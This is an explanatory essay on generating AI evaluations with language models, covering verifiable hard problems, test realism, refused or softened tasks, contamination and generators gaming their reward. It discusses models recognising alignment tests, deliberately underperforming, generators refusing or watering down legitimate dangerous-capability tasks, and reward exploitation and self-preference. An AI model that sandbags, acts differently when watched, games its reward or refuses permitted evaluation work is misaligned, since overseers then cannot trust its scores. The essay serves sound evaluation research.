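If a generator could write only tasks it can solve, its evaluations would saturate as soon as target models caught up with it. There are two ways around this limit.

One approach relies on checking being easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own work. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly.

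A model can also write a hard problem by starting from the answer. Differentiating √*x*(*e*ˣ − 1) takes a few routine steps and gives (*e*ˣ(2*x* + 1) − 1)/(2√*x*). Integrating that result to recover the original expression is much harder. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to write integration problems together with their answers. A program checked each answer by differentiating it. The problems that passed were challenging even for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

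*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for tasks in which an AI agent must prove a claim to a checking program. A construction agent searches the literature for special structures that make a hard problem manageable, builds one into the task, and hides it from the target model. GPT-5.6 Sol then receives the hidden structure and a reference solution, and must complete the task within ten minutes. At least one weaker model must fail. People reviewed all 100 finished tasks. Without the hidden information, GPT-5.6 Sol solved an average of 62.

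For parts of a cyber evaluation, the generator can fix the correct answer when it writes the task. For example, it can place a weakness on a random machine in a large network and record the location, even if it could not have found the weakness itself. It cannot fix the answer this way for the forged payroll request, because it cannot reliably predict which message would persuade a real clerk. If the generator simulates the clerk, the task measures whether the target model can persuade the generator, which may respond differently from a real clerk. The generator also cannot safely confirm that a new laboratory method for a dangerous purpose would work.

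Generated tasks have limits even when a program can check the answer. A generator can plant only the kinds of solution it can come up with. The check with GPT-5.6 Sol also excludes any task that this model cannot finish in ten minutes even when given the answer. A longer time limit or a stronger model would allow harder tasks.

A majority-vote answer key is a poor substitute for real verification. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) notes that such labels become less reliable as questions get harder, which is when an evaluator needs them most. Its method instead generates optimisation problems and measures their difficulty by how much work a standard solver needs. This scale is fixed, unlike a model's success rate, which depends on the model being tested.

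### Scenarios that the target model recognises as tests

Generated scenarios can look artificial. A fictional company may have a payroll clerk and a convenient weakness but lack the unfinished conversations and irrelevant files that real companies accumulate. If the target model detects that it is being tested, it may behave differently than in real use.

OpenAI describes an evaluation of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. The test made clear to the model that high scores could lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. In 52% of these samples, the model's reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison version. It still answered almost every question correctly, so there was little sign that it deliberately underperformed. Because the scenario openly mentioned evaluation scores, the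 52% does not show how often a model would recognise a generated payroll company as a test.

Recognising that a task is a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model then tries less hard. If the model could solve a share *p* of the tasks, recognises a share *q* of them as tests and deliberately fails a share *d* of those it recognises, its score is *p*(1 − *qd*). At *p* = 60% and *q* = 52%, the score stays at 60% if *d* is zero but falls to 44% if *d* is one half. In a test of what a model chooses to do, recognition is a problem even if the model tries its best, because trying to pass may include behaving well.

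An evaluator can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running two versions that differ only in the suspicious feature, as Apollo did, and comparing the scores and the reasoning. OpenAI gives some outside evaluators access to its models' reasoning for this purpose. The scores still matter because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluators could also measure realism directly by mixing 50 generated mailboxes with 50 real ones, stripped of private details, and asking people and language models to tell them apart. A reader who guessed would almost always get between 40 and 60 right. If readers score well above 60, the evaluator can ask them which details helped them identify the generated mailboxes.

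### Refused and softened tasks

A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse to write a dangerous-capability task. In Bloom, Gupta and colleagues give each agent the earlier explanation of what the evaluation measures and why it matters, partly to prevent refusals.

A softened task is harder to detect than an open refusal, which leaves an empty row in the traceability matrix. For example, a generator asked to test whether a model can help with a difficult laboratory step might write a question about the general science behind it. The task has the right label, so a target model that answers correctly seems to have the capability. Softening can also hide a capability, because a task may become impossible to solve if the generator leaves out details it treats as sensitive.

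The generator is likely to refuse most often when writing tasks for the most dangerous steps, which can distort the overall result. Suppose an evaluation should have 20 tasks on each of five steps. The target model solves 80% of the tasks on four steps and 30% on the bottleneck, for an average of 70%. If the generator refuses to write 15 of the 20 bottleneck tasks, the average rises to 77%, and only five tasks remain on the step that matters most.

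Evaluators should count refusals separately for each step and keep the missing tasks on the list. The hidden-label test can reveal softening, because a reader should not match a general science question to a specialised laboratory step. For the most hazardous subjects, a language model could write the harmless parts of the task, such as the file structure and the code that records results, while authorised experts supply the sensitive content. This saves less time but keeps the sensitive content out of the generator's output.

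### New tasks with familiar content

A generated task can be new but still closely resemble something in the target model's training data. The generator draws on its own training data, which may overlap heavily with the target model's. A newly generated hacking challenge could therefore be a well-known exercise with different file names.

Xu and colleagues told models to vary the topic, length and style of their texts, but found that each model's texts still resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled other models' texts. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts contained heavy repetition. The researchers also found that models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced this advantage but did not eliminate it.

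A dangerous-capability evaluation can still be valid when its tasks are familiar to the target model. If the model learned a general method in training and can apply it to a new network, it has the capability. The score is misleading only if the model remembers an answer it could not have worked out. *BeyondBench* (2025) separates recall from reasoning by generating reasoning problems with a program that chooses new values each time and computes the answers. Each of its simpler tasks has more than 10¹⁵ versions, so a model cannot memorise them all.

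OpenAI suggests testing whether a model can reproduce task-specific details before it starts the task. In the payroll example, an evaluator could show the target model only the opening instructions and ask it to guess the clerk's name and the location of the login. Correct guesses would suggest that the model has seen the task or that the generator's choices are predictable. Having a program pick these details at random makes them unpredictable, but someone still has to vary the underlying plan.

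### A generator with a reason to write weak tests

There is good evidence that generators exploit the way developers reward them. In Lai and colleagues' framework, the generator's reward for a problem is

*R* = *V*(1 − *s*)

where *V* is 1 if the verifier accepts the problem and its answer and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the share of attempts in which another model solves it. Without *V*, an impossible problem would earn the highest reward, because nobody can solve it. Lai and colleagues report that earlier systems without independent verification often produced invalid problems for this reason.

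A generator can also fit an evaluation too closely to the models used to build it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting the parts of its grader. During construction, the evaluation's share of correctly ordered model pairs rose from 65% to 75%. The researchers discarded the answers that GLM-5.2 had recorded, in case it had invented or selected them, and collected new answers from the same models. On the new answers, the finished evaluation ordered only 55% of the pairs correctly.

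Neither case requires an intention to protect a model. It would be more worrying if a generator deliberately wrote weak tests for itself or its successor, but these experiments provide no evidence of that. Self-preference shows that a model can give itself an advantage, but in a capability test that advantage would usually make the model look more dangerous. It is also slightly reassuring that Claude Sonnet 4's self-preference fell when Gupta and colleagues gave it more time to reason about choices that affected it, mainly because it more often recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

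Simple precautions are enough for now. A developer can avoid telling the generator which model the evaluation is for or which score would delay a release. The developer can also use another company's generator for some of the tasks and compare the results. The easiest way to make a dangerous model look safe is to write tasks that nobody can solve, so having a reference solution for each important task protects against both sabotage and ordinary mistakes.

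### What language models add

The realistic alternative to a generated evaluation is often a small or old one. Suppose the target model's true success rate is 50%. The standard error would be about 7 percentage points with 50 independent tasks written by experts, and 1.6 points with 1,000 independent generated tasks. If 7% of the generated tasks were unsolvable, their expected score would fall to 46.5%. The score from the generated set would still usually be closer to the true rate, even with the shared mistakes from the first example.

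Language models can also write new tasks soon after the old ones leak or saturate, and an evaluator can use different models for different parts of an evaluation. Gupta and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 most effective in conversations and GPT-5 better at simulating technical environments, so an evaluator could have Claude play the payroll clerk and GPT-5 simulate the company's computer systems. Using several models would also make it less likely that one model's habits shape the whole evaluation.

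Having many tasks no longer helps if the mistakes are concentrated in one step. If all 70 unsolvable tasks were among the 100 on forged requests, a model that could solve half of the sound tasks would score 15% on that step. Its overall score would still be 46.5%, so nobody would have reason to suspect a fault. Evaluators with only a few hours of expert review should use them on the bottleneck step.
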